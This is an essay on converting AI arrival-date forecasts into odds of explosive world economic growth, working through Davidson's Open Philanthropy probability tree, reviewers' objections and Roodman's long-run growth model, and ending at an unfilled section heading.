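# From AI timelines to odds of explosive economic growth

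## How an arrival date becomes a growth forecast

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It also equals the world's population multiplied by average income, since what buyers spend becomes someone's income. GWP has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could raise the rate above 30%, which they call explosive growth, and several groups have tried to estimate the odds of it.

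An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI first reaches some stated level of ability. To turn a timeline into odds of explosive economic growth, a forecaster must also estimate how likely such AI is to cause that growth and how long it would take.

Davidson (2021) used the 30% threshold in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, part of his work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and is about a third larger after a decade. At 30% a year, it doubles in 2.6 years and is nearly fourteen times larger after a decade. Davidson illustrates the difference with the spread of technology. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace. The first commercial mobile phone, released in 1983, cost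 about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk time. By 2021 there were some 3.5 billion smartphone users, a change that would have taken four years at the faster pace. Some sectors could lag, as long as the total grew ten times faster. Davidson adds that such growth would not necessarily be good for people.

Current growth is far from explosive. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Fund does account for AI, but only as a boom that is offsetting the damage from higher oil and gas prices.

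### Why machines that replace workers could speed up growth

Davidson begins with an example about laptops. If someone built a billion excellent laptops and gave them to the workers who would gain most from them, output would rise. A second billion would still help a little. But once the world had ten billion, the next billion would add almost nothing, because a laptop needs a person to use it and the supply of people is limited. If the same factory could also make AI systems that do any work a person could do on a laptop, the shortage of workers would disappear, and building more machines would keep raising output.

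The textbook growth model has the same feature. In it, output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is roughly one third. With labour fixed, doubling capital multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a gain of 26%. Doubling it again costs twice as much and adds another 26%. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, investment adds labour as well as capital, and doubling the stock of machines doubles output. Owners can then reinvest the extra output in more machines, which raises output again.

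The speed of the loop depends on what a machine worker costs. Suppose it costs as much to build as it produces in a year, and its owners put 30% of its output into additional machines after replacing the worn-out ones. The stock then grows by 30% a year. If it costs ten years' output, the same rate of reinvestment yields growth of 3%, about the world's current rate. Full replacement of workers therefore removes a limit on growth, but growth would be explosive only if the machines were cheap relative to their output.

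We can expect the cost to fall because AI systems that can do research will design better chips and more efficient software. Each dollar of investment will then buy more AI systems, which will produce more ideas. Davidson thinks the world has been through a similar feedback loop before. In his illustration, every hundred new ideas (a farming technique, say, or a custom that prevents disease) let the population double. A small early population needs 3,000 years to think of a hundred ideas. The larger population needs 1,000 years for the next hundred, and the one after that needs 300, so growth speeds up by itself. Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. New ideas then made people richer without increasing the population, and growth soon settled at a roughly constant rate. AI systems that do the work of researchers would restart the loop,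 because an economy can build them as fast as it can pay for them.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), the full study behind that summary, derives both loops from one principle: growth accelerates when there are increasing returns to the inputs that output can increase. Before 1880, those inputs were labour, capital and technology. Since then, they have been only capital and technology, which are not enough to make growth accelerate. AI would make labour one of those inputs again.

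The new loop accelerates only if AI systems multiply fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Over the past 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per person has grown at only a constant rate. The AI also has to be very broad. Davidson requires systems that can replace people in most jobs, including doing frontier scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. Any essential task that still needs a human becomes a bottleneck that holds back everything else. Davidson acknowledges that the historical precedent is also open to dispute. Most papers on long-run growth attribute the acceleration to a one-off change around the industrial revolution, such as a shift to production methods that need less land. If they are right, there is less reason to expect AI to repeat it.

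### Combining the two forecasts

A forecaster can therefore hold a confident view about when AI will arrive and still be unsure about growth. The law of total probability joins the two:

P(explosive by T) = ∫ f(t) q(T,t) dt + (1 − F(T)) q0(T), with t running from now to T.

Here f(t) is the probability density of the arrival date, and F(T) is the chance that the AI has arrived by year T. The conditional forecast q(T,t) is the chance of explosive growth by T if the AI arrives in year t, and q0(T) is the chance without such AI. The integral weights the chance that growth follows by T by the probability of each arrival date and adds up the results. The result is an unconditional forecast, which already averages over whether and when the AI arrives.

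Estimating q requires the most judgement. It helps to split it as q(T,t) = c·G(T − t), where c is the chance that the AI ever causes explosive growth and G(T − t) is the chance that the ramp-up lag is at most T − t years. The lag is the time between the AI's arrival and the growth it causes. For a toy example with invented arrival dates, let c be 50%, the lag be exactly ten years and q0 be zero.

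| AI arrives in | Chance | Earliest explosive growth | Adds to the odds by 2050 | Adds to the odds by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 2040 | 10% | 10% |
| 2040 | 20% | 2050 | 10% | 10% |
| 2050 | 15% | 2060 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 2070 | 15% | 2080 | 0 | 7.5% |
| 2095 | 10% | 2105 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2100 or never | 20% | none by 2100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 20% | 35% |

This forecaster gives AI a 55% chance of arriving by 2050 and explosive growth a 20% chance by the same year. For 2100 the figures are 80% and 35%.

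A twenty-year lag lowers the odds by 2050 from 27.5% to 10%, but the odds by 2100 only from 40% to 35%. The odds for both dates also scale with the conditional probability, c. At c = 10% the odds by 2100 are 7%, and at c = 90% they are 63%, so two people with identical timelines can give odds of explosive growth that differ by a factor of nine. The last term of the formula, a 1% chance of explosive growth without AI, would add less than half a percentage point to either total.

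Davidson gets his "at least 10%" for this century by multiplying one arrival probability by one conditional probability. This shortcut works when q is about the same for every arrival date that leaves time for the ramp-up. The formula has q inside the integral because q may vary with the arrival date. If AI comes early because progress is fast across the board, the ramp-up may be fast too, but if it comes early because someone set a low bar for "AI", growth may take decades to follow.

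### Which growth, and whose

The odds also move with the event that a forecaster chooses, sometimes by more than they move with the timeline.

A single year of growth above 30% could be a rebound. If a catastrophe cut GWP by a quarter, recovering to the old level within a year would count as 33% growth, with no new technology behind it. A careful forecasting question excludes this case, for instance by also requiring GWP to reach a new high. Sustained growth is a much harder condition to meet. One year at 30% might come from using idle factories and a backlog of inventions, but ten such years would multiply output about fourteen times and require the energy, materials and construction to match.

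A single country can grow much faster than the world as a whole. ABC News reports that India grew by 7.7% in 2025, more than twice the world rate. AI could widen such gaps because the industry is so concentrated. The United States and China account for over three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% while everyone else stayed at 3%, world growth would be just under 10%. A forecast of explosive growth in the United States could therefore be right even if world growth never came near the threshold.

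Growth per person is lower than total growth. Income per person in the countries at the technological frontier has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, while the world total has grown faster because population grew and poorer countries caught up. Davidson forecasts the total, partly because the long historical acceleration is clearest there. The choice of measure could matter far more with advanced AI, since it may be unclear who counts as a person. If AI workers count, an economy could grow by 30% a year by adding more of them while income per person stayed flat. Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can post forecasts, has two versions of a question about world GDP per person five years after AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people). The median answer is $25,700 counting only biological humans and $23,800 counting digital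 humans too, but fewer than twenty people answered each version, so the figures mean little.

The odds also depend on the growth threshold. Any year with growth above 30% is also a year with growth above 10%, so the odds of passing 10% must be at least as high. Part of the gap comes from timing. If the growth rate started at 3% and doubled every five years, it would pass 10% after about nine years and 30% after about seventeen. The rest comes from worlds in which growth speeds up and then levels off, perhaps because a few bottlenecks hold it at 15% permanently. Growth of 10% a year would still be extraordinary by any past standard, since GWP would double every seven years. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of explosive growth might well give a 25% chance of growth above 10%.

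### When the timeline already contains the growth

The formula works only if f describes the arrival of an ability and q describes what that ability does to the economy. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra combined the two in her 2020 draft report. She forecast transformative AI, which usually means AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, and defined it as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year. She gave it roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

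Under that definition, the AI has not arrived until the growth has, so the lag is zero, q is one, and the integral reduces to F(T). Apart from the slightly lower threshold, the timeline is the growth forecast. Multiplying Cotra's 80% by a 50% chance of explosive growth counts the same doubt twice.

Yet Cotra's method had little to do with output. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as an estimate of how much computation it would take to train the equivalent of a human brain, and of when developers would have that much. On this reading, her dates are for when AI reaches an ability, and growth is attached by definition. Davidson's summary mixes the two readings. One passage cites Cotra's 80% by 2100 as the chance of human-level AI, and another cites it as the chance of AI that drives growth of 20–30%. The same number can be right for both only if human-level AI is sure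 to cause such growth almost at once, which is the point in question.

Davidson took up the economics because of this link. If economists had strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, those reasons would rule out transformative AI this century on Cotra's definition, however capable the machines became. He concluded that economists have no such reasons. Using evidence about growth to check such a timeline is sound, but the reasoning becomes circular if someone then offers the timeline as independent evidence that growth will explode.

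Some newer timelines also assume a little growth, though far less than Cotra's definition does, because they are based partly on AI revenue. One method listed by the AI Futures Project extrapolates the revenue of AI companies until it makes up most of world output. Revenue was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The extrapolation adds some $75 trillion in its last year. If those sales came on top of the existing economy, GWP would already be growing explosively; if they replaced other sales, growth could stay modest. The project's forecasters call the idea a little silly but still give it some weight. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had made revenue one of their ways of estimating when AI will take over coding.

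### The timelines on offer in late 2026

Most current forecasters define AI by what it can do, which keeps the question of when it will arrive separate from the question of how it will affect growth. Their definitions differ, and their dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the late end of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this survey in April and May 2026, polling AI experts and superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is at the early end. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published it on November 10. Metaculus falls between them. The criteria in its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* include a two-hour Turing test in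 which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person.

| Source | The AI meant | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | A commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 |
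| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus | A single software system that passes the two-hour Turing test and other set tasks | Median November 2030, middle half March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
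| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Several of these numbers need adjusting before they can go into the formula. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by their 80% chance of that gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. The panel was also forecasting the year in which most of its own members will agree that AGI exists, which could come later than AGI itself. The definition excludes physical work, and an AI could meet it while costing five times as much as the worker it matches, in which case few employers would buy it. AGI in this sense could exist for years before it showed up in GWP, so it needs a long ramp-up lag.

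Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. A forecaster who sees a one-in-four chance of such a slowdown, and expects it to push arrival past 2027, would cut the group's 35–65% to about 26–49%. The group's dates have also moved quickly. By the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group reported almost no further change. Its dates shifted in November mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. The group infers that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of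 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of its August forecasts, the chance of that happening by November was below 4%.

That relies heavily on one estimate from one company, but the recent record favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's own survey, for example, asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, from a starting point of 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated this length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. Eighteen months of software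 benchmarks are a narrow test of a forecast that runs to 2065, but they are a reason to expect earlier dates than the panel does.

The wording of the question affects AGI forecasts as much as who answers it. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median arrival date was 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another.

Under the toy rule of a ten-year lag and a 50% conditional probability, the experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implies about a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2049. The Metaculus timeline implies at least 37%. But the two timelines should not use the same conditional probability. A system could pass a long Turing test without changing construction, farming or most of manufacturing, so the Metaculus date should have a lower conditional probability or a longer lag than a date for AI that can automate all white-collar work. The Superhuman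 AI Researcher is a more extreme case because it replaces only the staff of a few laboratories, who account for a tiny part of world output, and it can raise GWP much only through the systems it later invents.

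## Open Philanthropy's probability tree

Davidson estimated both when the AI arrives and whether explosive growth follows in an appendix to his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). He used a probability tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that path, and the chances of the paths that end in explosive growth add up to nearly 30%. In the report's main text, he commits only to "more than 10%".

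He offers the tree as a practical way to estimate a probability, and most of the inputs are his own judgement. Its advantage is that readers who disagree with an input can change it and see how the result changes.

### Will the AI arrive by 2080?

The tree begins with a thought experiment about "AI robots" that can each replace one human worker at lower cost. Davidson uses them because they are easy to put into a growth model, where they make capital a perfect substitute for labour in both production and research. He then looks for the least capable AI that would affect growth about as much. His "extremely rough-and-ready" answer is a virtual worker: one AI system, or several working together, that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. A virtual worker has no body, so this answer depends on it quickly developing the robotics needed for physical work. Davidson thinks it probably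 would, but does not give his reasons in the report.

Davidson sets the deadline at 2080 to leave time for the ramp-up. In the models he studied, growth could take a few decades to reach 30% even after the robots exist, because investors must first build enough of them to add noticeably to the human workforce. Suppose the first robots do 1% as much work as all human workers combined. If their number grows by 30% a year, they match the human workforce after nearly eighteen years. If it doubles every year, they need less than seven. Davidson expects the ramp-up to take years rather than decades, so he considers 2080 a conservative deadline. A later deadline would not raise the probabilities much. Cotra's best guess rises from 70% by 2080 to 80% by 2100, and Davidson's own earlier estimate rises from about 15% to about 20%.

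He combines three sources to get the chance of a virtual worker by 2080:

| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's framework, as Davidson adjusts it | 50% | 0.70 | 35.0 points |
| Survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 | 6.75 points |
| Davidson's earlier report | 15% | 0.15 | 2.25 points |
| Total | | 1.00 | 44%, which he rounds to 45% |

Cotra's low, middle and high estimates for 2080, all based on computing power, are 40%, 70% and 90%. Davidson chooses 50%, mainly because he puts less weight than she does on "short horizon" training, in which an AI learns from tasks that give quick feedback. He also suspects that explosive growth may require more capable AI than she assumes.

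The survey, which Katja Grace led and published in 2017, gave an average of about 60% by 2080 with one wording of the question and about 30% with another. Davidson's 45% is halfway between them. In his earlier report, he compared the search for AGI with past attempts at ambitious technologies and gave estimates from 4% to 30%.

Cotra's framework has the most influence on the result because of its weight. Using her low estimate would make the chance of a virtual worker 37%, and using her high estimate would make it 72%.

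### Would explosive growth follow?

The next question is whether such AI would tend to cause explosive growth if nothing unforeseen got in the way. Davidson sorts theories of growth into two groups. In accumulation models, incomes rise because people build up machinery or skills. In idea-based models, incomes rise because research improves technology.

Idea-based models predict explosive growth when AI robots do the work. In the notation used earlier, output approaches Y = A·K, because machines now supply the labour too. Technology improves at the rate dA/dt = A^φ·K, where a lower φ means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. If owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate s·A − δ, which rises as technology improves. The growing difficulty of finding ideas slows that improvement, but the number of machines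 available for research grows ever faster, so growth continues to accelerate.

Davidson puts about 80% of his weight on idea-based models. They can account for both the long acceleration before 1880 and the steady growth since, and studies that divide growth into its sources attribute most of it to productivity rather than to more machinery or skills. He then raises the 80% to 90%, because many of the other models also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. He lowers it to 80% again because all the models may fail in an economy where machines can replace everyone. Most of the remaining 20% therefore reflects model uncertainty rather than any particular theory in which AI robots leave growth unchanged.

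The other number, a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, is much less well supported. Davidson says he did very little research on the question. He lists candidates such as regulation, raw materials and slow experiments, but argues that people would have huge incentives to overcome them and that only one country would need to succeed.

The chance of explosive growth given the virtual worker is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. Davidson adds that if he had chosen this number directly, he would have said about 75%, so the 60% may be too low. Alternatively, thinking through the separate ways to fail may have corrected an overconfident first impression.

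### The eight paths

If a bottleneck stops growth from exploding, Davidson gives an 80% chance that growth passes 5% first. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, so 5% is possible for a large economy. If the virtual worker arrives but has no tendency to cause explosive growth, he gives a 50% chance that growth slows.

If no virtual worker arrives by 2080, he gives explosive growth a 2% chance. It might come from running copies of human minds on computers, from radical biotechnology or from something nobody has thought of. He considers this his least stable number and would accept 5–10%. Raising it to 10% would add only about four percentage points to the final probability.

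Otherwise he expects growth to slow. He assigns about 75% probability to theories in which each improvement in technology takes more research than the last, so that economic growth slows as population growth slows. He subtracts ten points because weaker AI might still help growth, which leaves a 65% chance of a slowdown.

| Virtual worker by 2080? | What happens | Calculation | Chance | Outcome |
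|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No bottleneck | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 27.0% | Explosive |
| Yes | Bottleneck after growth passes 5% | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 | 7.2% | Significant increase |
| Yes | Bottleneck before growth passes 5% | 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 | 1.8% | Exponential |
| Yes | No tendency to explode, growth holds up | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4.5% | Exponential |
| Yes | No tendency to explode, growth slows | 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 4.5% | Slower |
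| No | Growth explodes anyway | 0.55 × 0.02 | 1.1% | Explosive |
| No | Growth holds up | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.35 | 18.9% | Exponential |
| No | Growth slows | 0.55 × 0.98 × 0.65 | 35.0% | Slower |

Adding up the paths gives nearly the same four probabilities that Davidson published. The last column shows the same calculation with a 90% chance of the virtual worker.

| Outcome, by annual growth of GWP per person | Published | Tree | Tree at 90% |
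|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive: above 30% for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | 30% | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| Significant increase: above 5% for more than twenty years, starting before 2100, without explosive growth | 8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| Exponential: average between 1.5% and 5% | 25% | 25.2% | 16.0% |
| Slower: average below 1.5% | 40% | 39.5% | 15.4% |

The published figures add up to 103% because Davidson rounded them to avoid a false impression of precision. His 8% is still slightly higher than the inputs justify.

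The appendix also defines explosive growth more strictly than the main text, which requires only that GWP grow by more than 30% a year. In the appendix, growth per person has to stay above 30% a year for more than ten years, enough to raise average income from $10,000 a year, roughly today's world average, to about $138,000. A five-year boom at 40% would more than quintuple incomes but wouldn't count. The chance of at least one year above 30% should therefore be higher than 28%, though the tree doesn't show by how much. The appendix's definition is looser in one respect, since the fast period only has to begin before 2100.

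### Why the main text says "more than 10%"

In the main text, Davidson puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time above 30%, and the chance that explosive growth then follows above one in three. Multiplying these lower bounds gives an overall chance above 10%. His best guesses in the appendix are 45% and 60%. Each lower bound is at most two-thirds of the corresponding best guess, so their product is little more than a third of the tree's answer.

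Davidson uses the lower bound because it is the only part he considers robust. He is confident that explosive, exponential and slower growth each deserve more than 10%, but writes that on a different day he might put explosive growth as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Changing only the chance of a virtual worker would lower explosive growth to 15% if that chance were 22%, but would raise it to 60% only if arrival were certain. With the 75% conditional probability that he would have chosen directly, a 79% chance of arrival would give 60%.

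Davidson's 30% is the better number to compare with other forecasts because it is his central estimate, but 15–60% is a very wide range for one person looking at the same evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls the report useful as a thought experiment but "limited methodologically". That seems a fair description of the tree, which organises Davidson's judgements well but cannot make up for the thin research behind some of them.

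### What shorter timelines do to the answer

If a is the chance of a virtual worker by 2080, the tree reduces to

P(explosive) = 0.60·a + 0.02·(1 − a) = 0.02 + 0.58·a.

Each ten-point increase in a, the chance of the virtual worker, raises the chance of explosive growth by 5.8 points. The chance of explosive growth is 54% when a is 90% and 60% when a is 100%, and it can't go higher however early the AI arrives.

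Most current timelines are shorter than the one Davidson used. Even the forecasts of experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute, which are among the latest, imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. If their AGI counted as a virtual worker, the tree would give at least a 37% chance of explosive growth. For people who expect such AI within twenty years, the exact date hardly changes the tree's result, because 2027 and 2045 are both well before 2080.

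Most of the remaining disagreement is then about the conditional probability. A ten-point change in it moves the answer by 4.5 points at Davidson's original timeline probability of 45%, and by nine points at 90%. Someone who thinks a virtual worker has only a 10% chance of causing explosive growth gets 5.6% with the old timeline and 9.2% with the new one. For someone at 75%, the answer rises from 35% to 68%. Shorter timelines have widened the gap between them from 29 points to 59.

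### What the reviewers disputed

Open Philanthropy asked outside economists to review drafts of the report, and their strongest objections concern this conditional probability. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones declines to give a number but calls 30% growth very unlikely. He had already written about AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones, work that the report discusses at length.

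Jones first questions the use of history. Davidson notes that growth has already increased tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and suggests that it could do so again. Jones points out that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. The robust finding is a rise of about three percentage points, which is no precedent for a further rise of 27 points, from 3% to 30%. Davidson accepts that this weakens the argument. He replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and suggests counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the economy. Jones is right that the ratio proves little, but the tree does not depend much on it, because the 60% comes mainly from models of what happens when machines replace workers.

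Jones then calculates that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly a thousand times richer, by his rounding (about 700 times at exactly 30%). American incomes today are only about a hundred times what a person needs to survive. In that sense, the world would have to repeat all the progress in history several times over within a generation. Davidson answers that much early progress went into feeding more people instead of making each one richer, and that ten years at 30% would produce roughly as much progress as the last hundred years. In the second round, Jones allows that a limited period of such growth, such as a decade, seems more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. Since the tree's definition requires just over a decade, he and Davidson are closer on the tree's question than their opening exchange suggests.

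Jones and Davidson still disagree widely about bottlenecks. Jones argues that an economy's growth depends on the things it is bad at producing, because whatever it produces well becomes cheap and shrinks as a share of spending. For example, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine in 2018, but agriculture has fallen from about half of the economy to a couple of percent, so such gains in productivity barely affect GDP. Jones calculates that income per person would rise by only 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, while Davidson calculates that it would quadruple.

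The difference comes from how easily people can substitute one kind of output for another. In the standard formula, if AI becomes infinitely productive at a share m of equally important tasks and nothing else improves, output rises by a factor of

(1 − m)^(−σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is lower when the tasks are harder to do without. Davidson uses σ = 2/3, a value he describes as standard. With m at one half, that gives a factor of four. Jones's 50% would correspond to σ of about 0.37.

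Neither result is enough for the outcome in the tree. Quadrupling output would support 30% growth for a little over five years, and a 50% gain would support it for about a year and a half. Sustaining that rate for ten years requires output to grow nearly fourteenfold. By the same formula, AI would have to take over about 73% of tasks with Davidson's value and about 99% with the value that fits Jones's figure. The virtual worker might manage 73% without robots, but reaching 99% would require automating most physical work too. Davidson answers that AI would move beyond the first set of tasks. It could design robots for construction, or research things people would pay a great deal for, such as much longer lives.

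Jones doubts that full automation would be enough either. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster and may cause congestion. Large gains would require inventing a new way to travel, and invention requires experiments as well as theory. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its ideas, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one. This is a good objection to the equation dA/dt = A^φ·K, in which research simply speeds up with the number of AI researchers.

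Davidson also proposes routes to growth that need little new infrastructure. AI could give expert medical and legal advice, or guide less skilled workers through their jobs in real time. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about a hundred times the world average. Bringing everyone up to that level over eighteen years would take 30% annual growth. Jones replies that existing research on AI and growth does not address this kind of catch-up. Poor countries mostly fail to use technology that already exists, for reasons such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and the report does not explain how AI would solve those problems. Davidson thinks a shortage of skills is partly to blame, since highly skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries. That supports some rapid catch-up, but a hundredfold rise in world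 income would also put today's rich countries far above their current average.

Politics is the last major point. Workers and owners who stand to lose from AI will try to block it, and Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to have some success. Davidson concedes that this could cause significant delays. But he argues that if one region allowed full automation, others would copy it or watch it dominate the world economy. How long the region would take to dominate depends on its starting size. If it began with 5% of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would need about 22 years to reach 90%. World growth would then be around 27%, so the region would have to grow somewhat faster than 30% to raise world growth above the threshold.

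GWP may also not register the change at all. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, the economist Anton Korinek describes two trading islands, one inhabited by humans and the other by AIs. The humans sell oil and buy services. The AI island's economy nearly doubles every year, but its services are a small part of what humans consume, and its demand for energy raises the prices humans pay. Human GDP counts only what people consume or invest, so it grows modestly or falls. Korinek considers an AI take-off alongside a stagnant human economy one of his central scenarios.

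The tree has no branch for this case. If it applied to one in five of the worlds that would otherwise see explosive growth, the conditional probability would drop from 60% to 48%, and the rerun's 54% would drop to 43%. Such an outcome could count as a failed forecast or as a failure of GWP as a measure, depending on why someone wanted the forecast.

Korinek also wanted more weight on the possibility that none of the historical patterns will hold. He notes that someone who extrapolated the size of animals from single cells to dinosaurs would have expected creatures tall enough to reach the Moon. Davidson agreed and revised the report to say that every growth model may be missing something important. In the tree, this doubt accounts for the final cut from 90% to 80%, which is a small allowance for the possibility that the economy will be unlike any that the models describe.

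### Should the 60% depend on when the AI arrives?

Davidson uses the same 60% probability whether the virtual worker arrives in 2030 or 2080. Yet arrival in 2030 would leave seventy years this century for growth to take off, while arrival in 2080 would leave only twenty. This matters because many of the obstacles that Jones describes would delay growth, not prevent it. For example, thirty years of political resistance would rule out explosive growth this century if the virtual worker arrived in 2080, but not if it arrived in 2030.

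A toy calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose half of all bottlenecks disappear every thirty years, and take Davidson's 25% as the chance that one is still in place after twenty years. That chance falls to about 8% after seventy years, which raises the conditional probability from 60% to 74%, close to the number he would have chosen directly. In the tree, a bottleneck either prevents explosive growth or does not, with no allowance for delay. Davidson has since distinguished between delay and prevention in a related debate. His profile at Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, lists a September 2026 article whose title says that data bottlenecks will slow an "intelligence explosion" without preventing it. An intelligence explosion is runaway progress in AI itself, which could happen well before GWP responds.

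How AI is developed may matter as much as when it arrives. A system that arrives early because it is exceptionally good at software and mathematics may still be poor at managing a factory or finishing a long project that depends on other people. Such a system would not be a virtual worker, so a forecaster should not enter its arrival date in the tree as the date for one. Davidson is not confident that a disembodied AI with human-level analytic and scientific skills would be enough for explosive growth. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that such a system will exist by 2080, and 70% sure that, if it does, it will lead to a virtual worker by then. The chance of a virtual worker by 2080 is then 63%, and the tree gives a 39% chance of explosive growth, instead of the 54% it would give if the forecaster entered 90%.

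If a virtual worker arrives in 2030, the probability that it causes explosive growth by 2050 should be below 60%, even though the gap is the same twenty years that Davidson allowed between 2080 and 2100. An AI arriving in 2080 could use fifty more years of investment in factories, power grids and robots than one arriving in 2030. Davidson also thought in 2021 that the lack of any sign of acceleration in American economic data made explosive growth by 2040 less likely, while hardly changing the odds for the second half of the century. For explosive growth by 2100, the extra decades after a 2030 arrival are a reason to put the conditional probability above 60%.

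## Extrapolating ten thousand years of growth, or one century

A forecaster can also leave out the AI date and extrapolate output directly. This is still an unconditional forecast, because anything that speeds up growth, including AI, has to show up in output. Extrapolations from data starting in 10,000 BCE imply that explosive growth this century is likely or nearly certain, while those starting around 1900 put its probability well below 1%. Davidson's tree puts it at nearly 30%.

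### Roodman's model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one equation to GWP since 10,000 BCE:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is GWP in billions of dollars, and dY is its change over a short time dt. The s term is growth from reinvested output, the δ term is slow decay (δ is negative), and the last term adds random shocks of typical size σ. Shocks have lasting effects because a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy from which all later growth starts. Running the equation many times gives a distribution of possible futures.

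The most important number is B. Without the shocks, the growth rate is s·Y^B + δ, which is constant if B is zero and rises with the size of the economy if B is positive. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46%. With his estimates of s and δ, the equation gives growth of 0.016% a year for the $1.6 billion economy of 10,000 BCE and 7.1% for the $73.6 trillion economy of 2019.

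A positive B also makes output infinite on a definite date. Each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If the next doubling took 20 years, the following three would take about 14, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 63 years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found the same pattern in world population and dated the "doomsday" to Friday, 13 November 2026. The projection soon proved wrong. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, as Roodman noted in a blog post for Open Philanthropy.

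Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point as output rises. He thinks the instability could lead to collapse as easily as to abundance. In one simulation, he let production use up natural resources, and output shot up and then fell to zero.

Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047. Annual growth would first exceed 30% before then. Using the model, Davidson estimated a 10% chance that growth would pass this rate by 2034, a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2065. Roodman calculates the chance that output never explodes at about 10^−69. That figure is implausibly small because it leaves out model uncertainty, the chance that the equation itself is wrong.

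### Starting from today's growth rate

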